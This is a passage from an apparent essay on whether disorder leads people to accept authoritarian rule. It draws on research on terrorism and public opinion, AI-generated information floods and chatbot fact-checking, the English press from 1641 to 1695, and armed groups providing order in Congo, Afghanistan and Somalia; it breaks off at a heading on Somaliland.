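After the Manchester bombing, too, British voters overall became slightly less likely to name May, the sitting prime minister, as the best person for the job. People who feel the government has failed to protect them have a reason to replace it, and in a working democracy they may do so by voting for an ordinary opposition party. Fear therefore does not automatically help whoever holds power, and a leader who wants to exploit it has to persuade people that someone else was to blame for the failure.

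### Repeated attacks

The spread of AI might bring many attacks over several years, so it matters whether people get used to them. An analysis of 837 estimates from 170 studies of Islamist terrorism in Western democracies found no sign that they do. Reported effects shrank a little each year after 2001, but the decline disappeared once researchers accounted for the kind of study and the country, because early research had concentrated on the United States, where reactions were stronger.

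A closer comparison comes from London, where attackers struck at London Bridge in June 2017 and November 2019. Both attacks happened during election campaigns in which tens of thousands of people were using the same website to compare their views with the parties' policies. Researchers compared people who used it in the few days before each attack with people who used it in the few days after. Support for tough security policies rose by 0.15 to 0.20 of a standard deviation in 2017 and by 0.12 to 0.13 in 2019. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The difference between the two years was modest, and the website worded some questions differently in 2019. Both effects were still visible on election day, which was at most about two weeks after the attack.

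Fear can last longer after a very deadly attack. In monthly British surveys between 2004 and 2014, about 52 per cent of people surveyed in the month before an attack said the risk of terrorism was getting worse, compared with more than 75 per cent in the first few days after it. After the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, fear and anger stayed high for the four months that researchers examined. Fear and anger had returned to roughly their earlier levels a month after the Glasgow airport attack of 2007 and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013. Foiled plots to attack aircraft also alarmed people for a while.

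If the reaction to each attack fades with time, but later attacks provoke reactions as strong as the first, the frequency of attacks could matter more than their number. Suppose each attack raises support for emergency powers by 4 percentage points, and half of any increase disappears every two weeks. With one attack a year, support is back to normal within about three months. With one every two weeks, support soon settles into a cycle, from 8 points above normal just after each attack to 4 points above just before the next, so it stays raised even though each attack has only a small, temporary effect.

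Nobody has shown that the effects add up like this. Attacks in Western democracies have been too rare for researchers to test it, and people who face one every fortnight might become numb, despair of the government or learn to live with the danger. Godefroidt found that only 7 per cent of studies followed attitudes over time.

### Obedience and the pandemic

People can want to obey a protector without wanting to punish dissenters. Winter, Riordan and colleagues tried to separate these two desires in *Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat* (2023). They randomly assigned about 300 Americans to read about terrorism, COVID-19 or changing public attitudes in general. The terrorism text is unusually relevant here because it mentioned cyberattacks, stolen social security information and ransomware on oil pipelines as well as bombs. Participants answered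 half the authoritarianism questions before reading and the other half afterwards.

Compared with the neutral text, both threats appeared to increase submission. Neither reliably changed aggression towards people who don't conform, although the terrorism text may have raised it slightly. The terrorism text did raise attachment to conventional values. These effects would suit a ruler who offers protection in return for obedience, but would be less immediately useful to one who needs a public eager to persecute critics.

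The experiment supports that distinction only weakly, however. Winter and colleagues combined their data with expectations from their earlier research in New Zealand, and put the probability that each threat had increased submission at 98 or 99 per cent. Without those expectations, the probabilities fell to 90 per cent for terrorism and 86 per cent for COVID-19. The COVID-19 text did not make its readers more worried about COVID-19, presumably because they were already worried in September 2021. The experiment also took only about 15 minutes, and people can agree more strongly with statements about authority without being willing to accept a dictator.

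The pandemic was a much larger test, and simple versions of the theory predicted people's responses poorly. If danger makes people with an authoritarian predisposition want stronger government, they should have led the demand for lockdowns. Early findings supported this. Schnelle and colleagues report that Americans with more authoritarian attitudes were more willing to accept state controls, and that in Poland the outbreak increased both the desire for national unity and the rejection of people who departed from traditional sexual norms. But later research in several countries, including New Zealand and the United States, found that people with an authoritarian predisposition did not become keener on strict measures, while libertarians supported them more.

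Surveys of white respondents in England in 2012 and 2020 suggest a reason. Both covered the same ten threats, including terrorism, immigration, pandemics, climate change and burglary. People with high authoritarian scores were more likely than libertarians to see terrorism, immigration and weak borders as threats to the country, and less likely to worry about the economy and the environment. Concern about health and scarce resources rose across the population between the two surveys, but rose less among those with high authoritarian scores. Their predisposition seems to make them alert to outsiders and to breaches of shared norms rather than to every kind of danger.

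Political leaders may also have influenced people with an authoritarian predisposition, many of whom trusted right-wing politicians. Donald Trump and, at first, Boris Johnson played down the virus. The two English surveys also sampled different people, eight years apart, so they cannot be used to tell whether individuals changed their minds.

A computer failure with no known cause is more like a virus than a bombing because it gives people no enemy to hate. The people usually thought most likely to demand a strongman might not be very alarmed by it, at least until somebody persuaded them that foreigners or traitors were responsible. Libertarians might accept strict controls, as many did during the pandemic. But wearing a mask on a health official's advice is little evidence of willingness to submit to a despot. Winter and colleagues similarly argue that following sensible leadership in a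 pandemic can simply be a good decision. Some of the apparent demand for order in a crisis is demand for competent government.

### Asking about authoritarian government directly

Lucian Conway, a psychologist at Grove City College in Pennsylvania, used survey questions that bear more directly on the argument. *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures, with conservatives most affected* (Dolan, 2025) describes his analysis of World Values Survey data from 84,677 people in 59 countries. The survey asks people what they think of government by a strong leader, by the army, or by experts who decide without consulting the public. Conway compared their answers with their responses to more than 20 questions about threats, such as hunger, lack of medicine, neighbourhood crime, intimidation of voters and fear of war or unemployment.

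People who reported more threats were more likely to favour these forms of government in every region of the world. This remained true after Conway adjusted for age, sex, education, income and political views. The relationship was stronger on the right than on the left, and stronger in rich Western democracies than elsewhere. Dolan also describes an experiment in 25 countries in which people shown altered photographs of faces preferred more dominant-looking leaders when they imagined a war.

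The threats in Conway's survey are much closer to lasting disorder than a single bombing is. Someone who cannot get medicine and is afraid to walk home has lost some of the protection a state should provide. But respondents answered only once, so the causation could run the other way, with support for strongmen leading people to see more danger. Poor government could also cause both the threats and the disillusionment with democracy. And support for economists setting policy without a vote and support for a general doing so both raise the score on the same scale, although someone who likes the first idea may be horrified by the second.

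### From opinions to regimes

A small change in average opinion can matter a great deal when a policy is already close to majority support, so the same fright could have very different political effects in different countries. The cautious figure from Godefroidt's meta-analysis is a correlation of 0.072 for exposure to a specific attack. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and an effect of that size shifts everyone's opinion by the same amount. If 20 per cent of voters supported an emergency law before the attack, about 24 per cent would support it afterwards. If 45 per cent supported it before, nearly 51 per cent would support it afterwards.

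A coup needs even less support. A few commanders can seize a capital while most citizens disapprove, if enough soldiers obey and enough civilians stay at home. Polls about liberty and security are weak evidence of how those soldiers or civilians would behave, but they may be better evidence of how far an elected leader can go. Godefroidt notes that politicians who want to stay in office may adopt harsher policies because they believe frightened voters want them, even if the voters' views have changed only slightly.

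People can want tougher policy without wanting a new regime. Several democracies have passed severe security laws during decades of terrorism and kept holding elections. But public consent can go much further when people have lived with gangs rather than occasional attacks. In El Salvador, a large majority has supported years of emergency rule.

The research is weakest on countries of that kind. Of the 326 studies in Godefroidt's meta-analysis, only seven took place outside the West and Israel: two in Nigeria and one each in Colombia, Egypt, Morocco, Pakistan and South Africa. Godefroidt found few or no studies from several of the countries that terrorism has hurt most, including Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Most respondents in the West and Israel could still go to work, withdraw money and call the police after seeing news of an attack. Their answers therefore don't show how much liberty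 people would give up after months of being unable to do these things.

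## Information floods and the wish for an arbiter of truth

Disorder can also mean the loss of agreed facts. If easily made AI text, images and video leave people unable to tell true reports from false ones, they may tire of trying and welcome an authority that offers to settle what is true. That authority would then influence what everyone believes, including about its own conduct.

### Why a flood makes an arbiter valuable

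Suppose 100 damaging recordings of politicians are circulating. Forgery is expensive, so 95 of them are real, and a viewer who believes them all will rarely be wrong. Then forgery becomes cheap, and 300 more fakes appear that viewers can't distinguish from the real ones. Now only 95 of the 400 recordings are real, so a sensible viewer gives each one a 24 per cent chance of being real. The 95 real recordings are as good evidence as before, but journalists have to check four times as many recordings to find them.

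If an arbiter then examines every recording and judges 19 out of 20 correctly, a recording it approves has about an 86 per cent chance of being real, so people have good reason to listen. But the arbiter also gains the power to bury evidence. A rejected recording would still have had an even chance of being real before the flood, but afterwards the chance is below 2 per cent. An arbiter with a long record of honest work could reject one real recording of a friend taking a bribe, and most people would reasonably dismiss the recording.

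Ten independent newspapers would be just as useful as a single arbiter with the same track record, and viewers might notice if one rejected a recording that the other nine approved. An information flood concentrates power only if people prefer one source to several, or if the other sources disappear or lose their credibility.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for what a liar gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. The more people know about convincing fakes, the easier it is to believe such a denial.

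Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal over a politician's remarks. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake, and others saw none. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what to believe, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

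After written reports, these replies raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 of a standard deviation respectively. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a claim of misinformation. The claims worked better than an apology and even won over some supporters of the other party. With video, only one of four tests found a gain in support.

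Schiff and colleagues ran the last of these experiments in November 2022, when convincing AI video was still rare. Viewers now have more reason to doubt a video, so politicians may find it easier to dismiss one.

The claims improved people's opinion of one politician but did not reduce their trust in the media generally, so the experiments give little support to the idea that false denials send people looking for a new authority. The liar's dividend matters more to the fourth link of the argument, the failure of institutions to limit a ruler. Voters and courts need evidence to hold a leader to account, and a leader who can dismiss that evidence avoids accountability even if nobody wants an arbiter of truth.

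Doubt about evidence can also endanger a government. Schiff and colleagues note that in Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur an unsuccessful military coup.

### The need for closure

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski describes a "need for cognitive closure", the desire for any answer rather than confusion and ambiguity. People with a strong need for closure seize on whatever answer is available and hold on to it when new evidence contradicts it. The need varies from person to person, but noise, time pressure and tiredness can raise it temporarily. A constant stream of conflicting reports might do the same.

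*Need for Closure and Perceived Threat as Bases of Right-Wing Authoritarianism* (De keersmaecker, Roets and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which raising the need for closure made people conform more and reject those who disagreed with the group. It also made groups more likely to develop autocratic leadership. These results come close to supporting the claim that a greater need for closure could help strongmen gain power, although a small laboratory group risks little by letting one member dominate for an afternoon.

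Their own study surveyed 588 Dutch adults in 2010 and most of them again a year later. People with a greater need for closure scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, with a correlation of 0.40. But the link was strong only among people who saw little threat in society. It almost vanished among those who saw a lot, because in that group people with a low need for closure were about as authoritarian as the rest. If floods of information make people more authoritarian through this need, they may have the most effect in a society that otherwise feels safe and add little once people are frightened.

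The need for closure also only weakly predicted whose authoritarianism would rise over the year, and the result could have been due to chance. Wanting an answer doesn't mean wanting everyone to have the same one, since someone tired of conflicting reports can simply believe their own party. De keersmaecker and colleagues cite research in which uncertainty led people to affirm the ideology they already held, whether left or right.

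### The English press, 1641 to 1695

England had something like an information flood in the 1640s. Before then, the Crown had controlled printing. The Company of Stationers, the London guild of printers and booksellers, helped police the presses in return for protection from competition. The royal court of Star Chamber tightened the rules in 1637, but Parliament abolished the court in July 1641, and the rules lapsed.

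Publishing surged in 1641 and 1642. Clegg (2009), in *The end of censorship*, quotes a count of 2,177 titles for 1641, more than in any previous year, and 4,188 for 1642, a total no year matched again until the eighteenth century. Rutgers University Libraries' *Pamphlet Wars* gives a slightly lower count of 2,042 for 1641, still more than three times the number for 1639.

In April 1643, the Stationers petitioned Parliament in the hope of regaining their old position, as Deazley (2008) describes in *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643*. Rivals were opening shops and pirating the guild's books. The Stationers warned that errors and heresies multiply when governments neglect printing, and argued that nobody else could police the presses as effectively as they could. They also asked Parliament to protect their property in the titles they published.

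In June 1643 Parliament ordered that nobody print a book or pamphlet without a licence and an entry in the Stationers' register. It complained of "false, forged, scandalous, seditious" papers, and of so many secret presses that no effort could find all the offenders. Less than two years after abolishing the court of Star Chamber, Parliament had rebuilt much of its licensing system. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 1995) reports that critics such as the poet John Milton could hardly tell the new rules from Star Chamber's rules of 1637. But the new rules only partly worked, and a rowdy popular press helped the English get used to publishing without prior approval.

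Charles II tried again to regulate printing after the Restoration. In 1662 his secretary of state told the House of Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a great cause of the rebellion. The king considered the printing bill more important to the kingdom's peace than any other except the one on its armed forces. According to Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008), the bill became law nine days later.

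The flood of print and the demand to control it might both have been products of the civil war. The timing counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because a House of Lords committee was already investigating unlicensed pamphlets in March 1641, about 17 months before the war began. But Parliament and the king were already in a bitter dispute, which gave people more to write about and made the authorities more afraid of what was printed. Clegg notes that some historians of the book doubt that the end of licensing contributed as much to the surge as others have claimed.

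A better test came in 1695, when the Licensing Act expired and England was not in a civil war. The number of newspapers printed each year rose from less than a million in 1690 to 14 million in 1780, according to History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century*. Governments taxed newspapers and prosecuted their critics for seditious libel, but licensing did not return. The Commons had let the Act lapse for mostly practical reasons, including its failure to stop seditious books and the Stationers' guild's abuse of its monopoly. Locke, who advised one of the members responsible, had made much the same complaint about the guild.

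A flood of print therefore did not always lead to licensing. Rulers imposed it in 1643 and 1662, when they feared for their own survival, but managed without it after 1695. The case also provides little evidence of public demand for control, since the people known to have asked for it were politicians, a king and a guild that was losing money. Oliver Cromwell, who took sole power in these years, relied on an army. The English case is better evidence that a flood gives the powerful a reason, or an excuse, to take control of information than that it leads ordinary readers to ask for such control.

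### Governments and platforms as arbiters

Many people accept official limits on false information. In Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025), 51 per cent of Americans said the government should restrict false information online even if this limited freedom of information, up from 39 per cent in 2018 but down from 55 per cent in 2023. Support fell between 2023 and 2025, while AI writing and image tools spread quickly. The argument predicts the opposite, though much else changed in those years.

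Americans' support for restrictions seems to depend on who would impose them. Democrats' support was highest under Joe Biden and lowest under Donald Trump, falling from 70 per cent in 2023 to 58 per cent in 2025. Republicans' support fell after Biden took office. An official arbiter that only the president's supporters trust would not restore agreement on facts, although a president with obedient courts and police might not need the other side's trust.

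A larger share of Americans, 60 per cent, wanted technology companies to restrict false information, but by then the companies were becoming less willing to do it. Meta, which owns Facebook, had announced that it would end its fact-checking programme. X, formerly Twitter, relies on Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and rate one another's work.

These notes reach only a small share of the posts that people doubt. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 29,294 posts that X users had asked Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to verify in January and February 2026. Only 3.3 per cent carried a visible note. Under its rules, X also does not display notes confirming that a post is true, so almost 3,000 such notes written by volunteers never appeared below the posts.

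### Asking a chatbot

People who doubt a post on X can ask "@grok is this true?" and usually get a public answer within seconds. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service, between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren collected a 10 per cent sample of requests, which implies about 8,000 a day that use just a few common phrases.

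AI may also be replacing the volunteers. A study reported by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that people wrote and rated fewer Community Notes after Grok's launch than earlier trends would have suggested. AI programs now write notes too, and in January 2026 they produced about 18 per cent of those that X displayed as helpful.

Outside X, the habit is less common. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (2026) found that 10 per cent of people in its international survey used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. About a third of these users, or roughly 3 per cent of everyone surveyed, asked chatbots how reliable a news source was. This use ranked highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where people trust the news less. This is some evidence that people turn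 to AI when they doubt other arbiters of truth.

In 2025, AI chatbots' fact-checks were useful but far from authoritative. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts both had checked and directly contradicted each other on 13.6 per cent. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 64 per cent of the time. In a later version of the study, which used 188 posts, the rates were almost equal, at 57.9 per cent for Grok and 59.3 per cent for the professionals. Models have improved a great deal since then, but if professionals disagree on about two posts in five, even an excellent model will give many answers that reasonable people reject.

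Mistakes matter most in an emergency, when few facts are available and people can't wait. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) describes chatbots giving further falsehoods to people who asked about rumours during that year's four-day conflict between India and Pakistan. A month later, during the war between Israel and Iran, Grok made errors about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). The video had more than 6.8 million views.

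People tend to believe chatbots even when the chatbots are wrong. In two experiments with 705 Americans, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) found that talking to a chatbot generally made people trust true headlines more and false ones less, largely regardless of whether the chatbot shared their politics. But participants also changed their minds when the chatbot's verdict was incorrect or inconclusive. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could therefore mislead people who do not share its politics, at least until they noticed a pattern.

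Outside the laboratory, people know which company made a chatbot. Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact-check they knew came from Grok, but not to one they knew came from Perplexity. AI could give each party's supporters their own arbiter of truth, as partisan newspapers and television channels already do.

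It is also unclear how many people want an AI arbiter. Only 20 per cent of people in the Reuters Institute's survey trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37 per cent who trusted most news. Trust in chatbot news was higher among chatbot users, at 44 per cent. That could mean trust will grow as more people use chatbots, or that people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them.

### Confusion without an arbiter

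The flood itself may do less damage than many people feared. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in 2025 that AI fakes had shown little measurable effect on elections so far. People see only a small part of what is online, and many already have firm political loyalties, so even a large increase in fakes may change few votes.

Studies from 2026 suggest that people also doubt things that are true. Of Grok's clear verdicts on posts that people had questioned, 51.4 per cent rated the post true. Perplexity agreed with most of a sample of these verdicts. People who ask Grok are not typical of the public, and some ask only to mock the person who posted. Still, Wack and Warren cite experiments in which warnings about misinformation made people less inclined to believe accurate information too. Fear of a flood of fakes could therefore weaken agreement on facts even if few people believe the fakes.

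This kind of doubt may produce cynicism rather than a search for one trusted voice. The Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026) found trust in news at its lowest since the survey began measuring it in 2015. Over roughly the same period, Americans' support for government limits rose and then fell.

A would-be strongman may prefer to keep people confused. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes how the Chinese government floods the internet with distracting material as well as blocking what it dislikes. Most readers don't bother to look for unwelcome news that takes some effort to find. Cheap AI content would make flooding easier for any government, and also for a politician who doesn't yet control one. He could offer his own followers certainty while making everyone else's sources harder to trust. As long as his opponents could not agree on the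 evidence against him, he would not need the whole country to accept him as its arbiter of truth.

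## State collapse, warlords and movements that impose order

People can want order for years without getting it, because order requires someone who can stop the violence and finds it worthwhile to do so. After their states collapsed, some countries came under a single movement within a few years, others stayed divided among dozens of armed groups, and a few negotiated a government without a strongman.

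### Bandits who settle down

The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) explains how a ruler can emerge from anarchy even if nobody asks for one. Olson doubts that large populations ever agree to set up a government, as Hobbes imagined. In a band of 50 or 100 hunters, each family gains enough from peace to make some effort for it. In a society of a million, someone who tries to establish order bears all the risk and gets about a millionth of the benefit, so almost everyone waits for somebody else to act.

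Olson found an alternative explanation while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord. Feng taxed his territory heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson calls raiders who take what they can and leave "roving bandits", and a warlord who stays and taxes the same people year after year a "stationary bandit". A stationary bandit has a reason to keep other thieves away and to leave people part of what they produce, because they won't plant or build if they expect to lose everything.

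Suppose the people of a district produce output worth 100(1 − t) when they expect a bandit to take a share t of it. His revenue is then 100t(1 − t). If he takes a fifth, people produce 80 and he collects 16. If he takes four-fifths, they produce only 20 and he again collects 16. He does best by taking half, which gives him 25 and leaves the people 25. Where people expect roving bandits to take everything, they produce nothing, so the bandits get nothing.

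The settled bandit leaves people better off than the raiders did, but this district would produce 100 if nobody robbed it. Olson also argues that a ruling majority would take less than a dictator would, because its members earn a living in the economy they tax. If the majority earned a third of the district's after-tax income, its best tax rate would be 25 per cent, and output would be 75 instead of the 50 produced under the bandit.

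A stationary bandit's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 in tax each year. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last 20 years collects 200 by taxing it. One who expects to last five years would collect only 50, so he does better by seizing the mill. Olson writes that an autocrat who doesn't care about the future becomes a roving bandit again. The rulers with the most reason to treat their subjects tolerably are therefore the ones who feel sure of keeping power, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for anyone worried about lock-in.

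Rulers may also want things other than revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), objects that Olson treats a stationary bandit much like a profit-maximising business, and that Stalin and Mao were not profit maximisers.

### When protectors compete or create the danger

Olson's bandit has no rivals in his own territory. *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) considers what happens when there are several bandits. In its simplest example, there is no government, and peasants divide their effort between farming and guarding the harvest. They do best by spending half their effort on guarding, which lets them keep half of what they grow. A peasant who could produce 1 unit in perfect safety therefore grows 0.5 and keeps 0.25. Half the population turns to banditry, which yields the same 0.25 each,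 so 100 people produce only 25 units in total.

A ruler then hires guards and drives out the bandits, but the guards can also rob the peasants. In one of Konrad and Skaperdas's examples, the ruler is better at taking goods than the bandits were. Peasants spend two-thirds of their effort protecting their goods, mostly from him, and end up with about 0.15 units each, roughly 40 per cent less than under anarchy. Total output can still rise to almost 30 units if the ruler needs few elite troops. The country would then have no bandits and a larger economy, but nearly everyone would be poorer. In this model, peasants gain from a ruler only if they can resist him better than they could resist bandits, which is close to Locke's complaint about the lions.

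Peasants tied to their land usually can't leave for a protector who takes less, so competition between protectors doesn't help them. Instead, lords fight one another for territory and the people in it. Each lord has to hire warriors against the rest, and new lords keep appearing as long as ruling pays better than farming. When lords and bandits are equally good at taking things, this continues until lords and their armies consume nearly all the gains from organised protection. Total output is then hardly higher than it was under anarchy, and each peasant keeps exactly as much as before.

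In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, peasants would do best to protect themselves collectively, but each is tempted to leave the guarding to neighbours. Self-governing groups therefore stay small and have to spend too much on defence against larger predators. The model leaves out the institutions of modern representative democracy, so its conclusions apply best to places where the state has lost control.

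Frightened people may hope to avoid all this by setting conditions before they hand over power. But Boix (2014) points out in *State building in historical perspective* that a ruler has little or no incentive to honour those conditions once he has a monopoly on force.

A protector can also be the source of the danger. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) defines a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and charges for protection from it, like a gang that makes a shopkeeper pay to prevent fires the gang would start. A legitimate protector provides a shield that people need but has little control over whether the danger appears. Tilly thought that many governments acted much like racketeers when they invented or provoked foreign threats, or when their own taxes and repression were the greatest threat to their citizens' livelihoods.

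A racketeer needs people to stay afraid, so paying him may not end the disorder. But Tilly also argued that when ordinary Europeans resisted rulers' demands for soldiers and taxes vigorously enough, the rulers conceded guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Since the 1990s, the Congolese government has had little control over large parts of the country's east, where armed groups collect taxes and run their own courts and administrations. In *On the Origins of the State* (2018), the economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra studied when such groups settle in one place and how this affects the people they rule. Ten surveyors used residents' memories to reconstruct the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites for each year from 1995 to 2013.

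He compared places with different minerals as world prices changed. In 2000, Sony announced a games console whose components needed coltan, a bulky ore mined in the region. The price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose after 2006 and by 2012 was up to six times as high as before. Local armed groups had almost no influence on either increase.

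Porters carry coltan out of the mines in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, which they can't hide from a tax collector, while miners can easily hide a day's gold. When coltan became valuable, armed groups first fought over the areas that had it, then settled at the mines, taxed the ore on its way out and guarded the workers. When the price of gold rose, they settled in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings, and there they sold work permits and taxed the food markets.

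Doubling the US price of coltan raised an index of how far armed groups taxed, guarded and controlled the use of force at coltan mines by 0.16 of a standard deviation. Doubling the gold price raised a similar index in gold villages by 0.33. Villagers had presumably wanted safety before prices rose, but higher prices increased what an armed group could earn by providing it.

Whether villagers benefited depended on which group settled in their village. Sánchez de la Sierra judged their welfare by livestock purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia than with no settled group, and 0.32 higher under members of the Congolese army, who were running illegal rackets for their own profit. Groups representing foreign ethnic interests brought no reliable gain and carried out 60 per cent of the 931 attacks on villages that the surveyors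 recorded.

Militias might have chosen villages that were already doing well. To address this, Sánchez de la Sierra also used a peace agreement that led many groups to withdraw from 2003 onward, and compared villages that lost a militia with villages that had no settled group in 2002. The estimated benefit of having a militia was even larger, at 0.71 of a standard deviation. This estimate assumes that the agreement affected the two sets of villages differently only through the militias' withdrawal.

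*On the Ends of the State*, a follow-up by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, tested Olson's claim about time. It studied villages where an international military operation made it permanently impossible for armed groups to collect regular taxes. The groups that had taxed, administered and protected these villages began to rob them violently. A government that drives out a settled protector without replacing it may therefore leave people in more danger.

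One of the best organised armed groups in eastern Congo, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017. It controlled 108 villages, taxed 38,480 adults, took a census, punished theft and tax evasion, and had an anthem. But 132 armed groups were active in the region that year, and none came close to ruling all of it. Armed groups can create something like a state in many places at once without any of them taking over the whole territory.

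### The Taliban, 1994 to 1996

In Afghanistan, one group did take over most of the country. Rival commanders had divided it among themselves after the communist government fell in 1992. Around the southern city of Kandahar, commanders hung chains across the roads and charged every truck that passed. Some of their men robbed, kidnapped and raped people.

Separate tolls can ruin trade even if each commander asks for little. A trader who expects a profit of $400 on a truckload of goods would keep $100 after passing ten checkpoints that charge $30 each. If five more commanders set up checkpoints at the same price, the trip would lose money. All the commanders would earn more if they agreed on a lower total, but none of them can make the others keep to it.

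The Taliban, a movement of clerics and religious students, promised to disarm the commanders, make the roads safe and apply Islamic law. In the autumn of 1994 they captured the border town of Spin Boldak, freed a Pakistani convoy that commanders had seized, and took Kandahar. They removed the chains and charged trucks a single toll.

People who moved goods through the area had the clearest reason to pay for this. The political scientist Aisha Ahmad notes in *The Security Bazaar* (2015) that smugglers in the Afghan–Pakistani borderlands helped finance the Taliban in 1994. According to the journalist Ahmed Rashid, truckers in one border town gave the movement about $130,000 in a single day in March 1995. According to a review in Reading Religion, Ahmad's book *Jihad & Co*, which covers Afghanistan, Pakistan and Somalia, argues that traders formed such alliances because a religious movement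 could protect them across tribal lines, so they no longer had to deal with each tribe's strongman.

The Taliban also received supplies, fuel and military advice from Pakistan, money from Saudi Arabia, and recruits from religious schools in Pakistan, so it is hard to say how far local support alone would have taken them. They captured Herat in 1995 and Kabul in September 1996, after shelling the capital for months. Many people in Kabul had wanted the fighting between commanders to end, but they had not chosen the Taliban to end it.

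By 1998 the Taliban held every major Afghan city and had banned musical performances, sporting events and education for girls, according to getAbstract, which publishes book summaries. It also barred women from most jobs. The traders who had paid for safe roads lost much less than women and girls did. A group with money can buy order that harms other people, and public opinion as a whole may matter little.

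The Taliban never defeated their opponents in the north-east. The United States and its Afghan allies overthrew the first Taliban government in late 2001. Afghan courts, elections and legislatures played no part in removing it. The Taliban's early rule was therefore a clear case of consolidation of power, although they held the capital for only five years. They returned to power in August 2021.

### The Islamic Courts in Somalia

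Somalia's government collapsed in 1991. *Somalia's evolving political market place* describes the following decade as a "competitive oligopoly", a market with a few rival sellers, in which armed groups lived by looting and extortion. Ahmad interviewed the traders who had to buy protection from them. One said a checkpoint fee had risen from 1,000 to 100,000 shillings in two years, partly because of inflation. A 15-minute drive could take five or six hours. The company that ran El Ma'an port needed 1,000 guards and spent 80 per cent of its revenue on security.

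Islamic courts were already settling disputes within clans. In 1999, leading businesspeople in Mogadishu, the capital, refused to pay the warlords, hired away many of their gunmen and put them under the courts' command. But each court had authority only over its own sub-clan, so a thief could rob a shipment in the next neighbourhood and escape punishment by going home. Between 2004 and 2006, Sheikh Sharif, a court leader, organised the merger of 12 courts into the Islamic Courts Union.

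Businesses paid for the expansion. One trader who helped lead the effort told Ahmad that businesses gave $1,000 a month for each district in early 2004 and $10,000 from mid-2005. Ahmad estimates from her interviews that 70 to 75 per cent of Mogadishu's business community had contributed voluntarily by 2006. As the warlords lost this income, they could no longer pay their men, many of whom joined the courts' militia. In June 2006 the courts drove the warlords out of Mogadishu, and they soon controlled most of the countryside.

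Ahmad argues that the courts won because they could sell security more cheaply. If a militia costs $10,000 a month and only 100 businesses from one clan will pay for it, each owes $100. If 400 businesses from several clans trust it, each owes $25, provided that the same force can protect them all. Islamic law made trust across clans possible because every clan already recognised it. The head of one Mogadishu market said that for every $100 the warlords had extorted, traders could give the courts $35 to get rid of them.

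A 2009 survey supports Ahmad's emphasis on price. Her team asked 1,003 Mogadishu businesspeople living temporarily in Nairobi under which of four arrangements they had done best. They were also asked to rate on a five-step scale how much they remembered paying for security. Each step up in the warlords' charges made people about a third more likely to choose the courts over the weak transitional government that preceded the courts. Each step up in the courts' own charges halved that likelihood. Contrary to expectation, people who most firmly believed that good Muslims respect property were only about half as likely as others to choose the courts.

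Only 20 per cent of the businesspeople said they had done best under the courts. More than half chose the transitional government of 2000 to 2004, which had almost no power, and 16.5 per cent chose having no government at all. They answered after the courts had fallen, and doing well in business under a regime is not the same as supporting it. Still, the answers suggest that traders had backed the courts to lower their costs, and that many felt no attachment to the strong authority they had helped to create.

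The traders soon found they could not control the courts. The courts moved against the trade in cigarettes and in qaat, a leaf that many Somalis chew as a stimulant. The owner of a large cigarette business, one of the courts' main financiers, told Ahmad he could not stop supporting them because they had become too powerful. The traders had been able to withhold money from a dozen competing warlords, but they had no similar leverage over the courts, which held a monopoly.

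A US-backed Ethiopian invasion overthrew the courts around the end of 2006, about six months after they took Mogadishu. Nobody can know whether they would have become a lasting dictatorship, split along clan lines or made room for rivals. The invasion stopped them from consolidating power, but it also opened the way for a more violent protector, their militia al-Shabaab, which survived and became more extreme. By 2010 al-Shabaab controlled most of the countryside and was collecting tens of millions of dollars from the port of Kismayo. In 2012 it announced a formal merger with al-Qaida.

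### Somaliland and the warlords who chose elections

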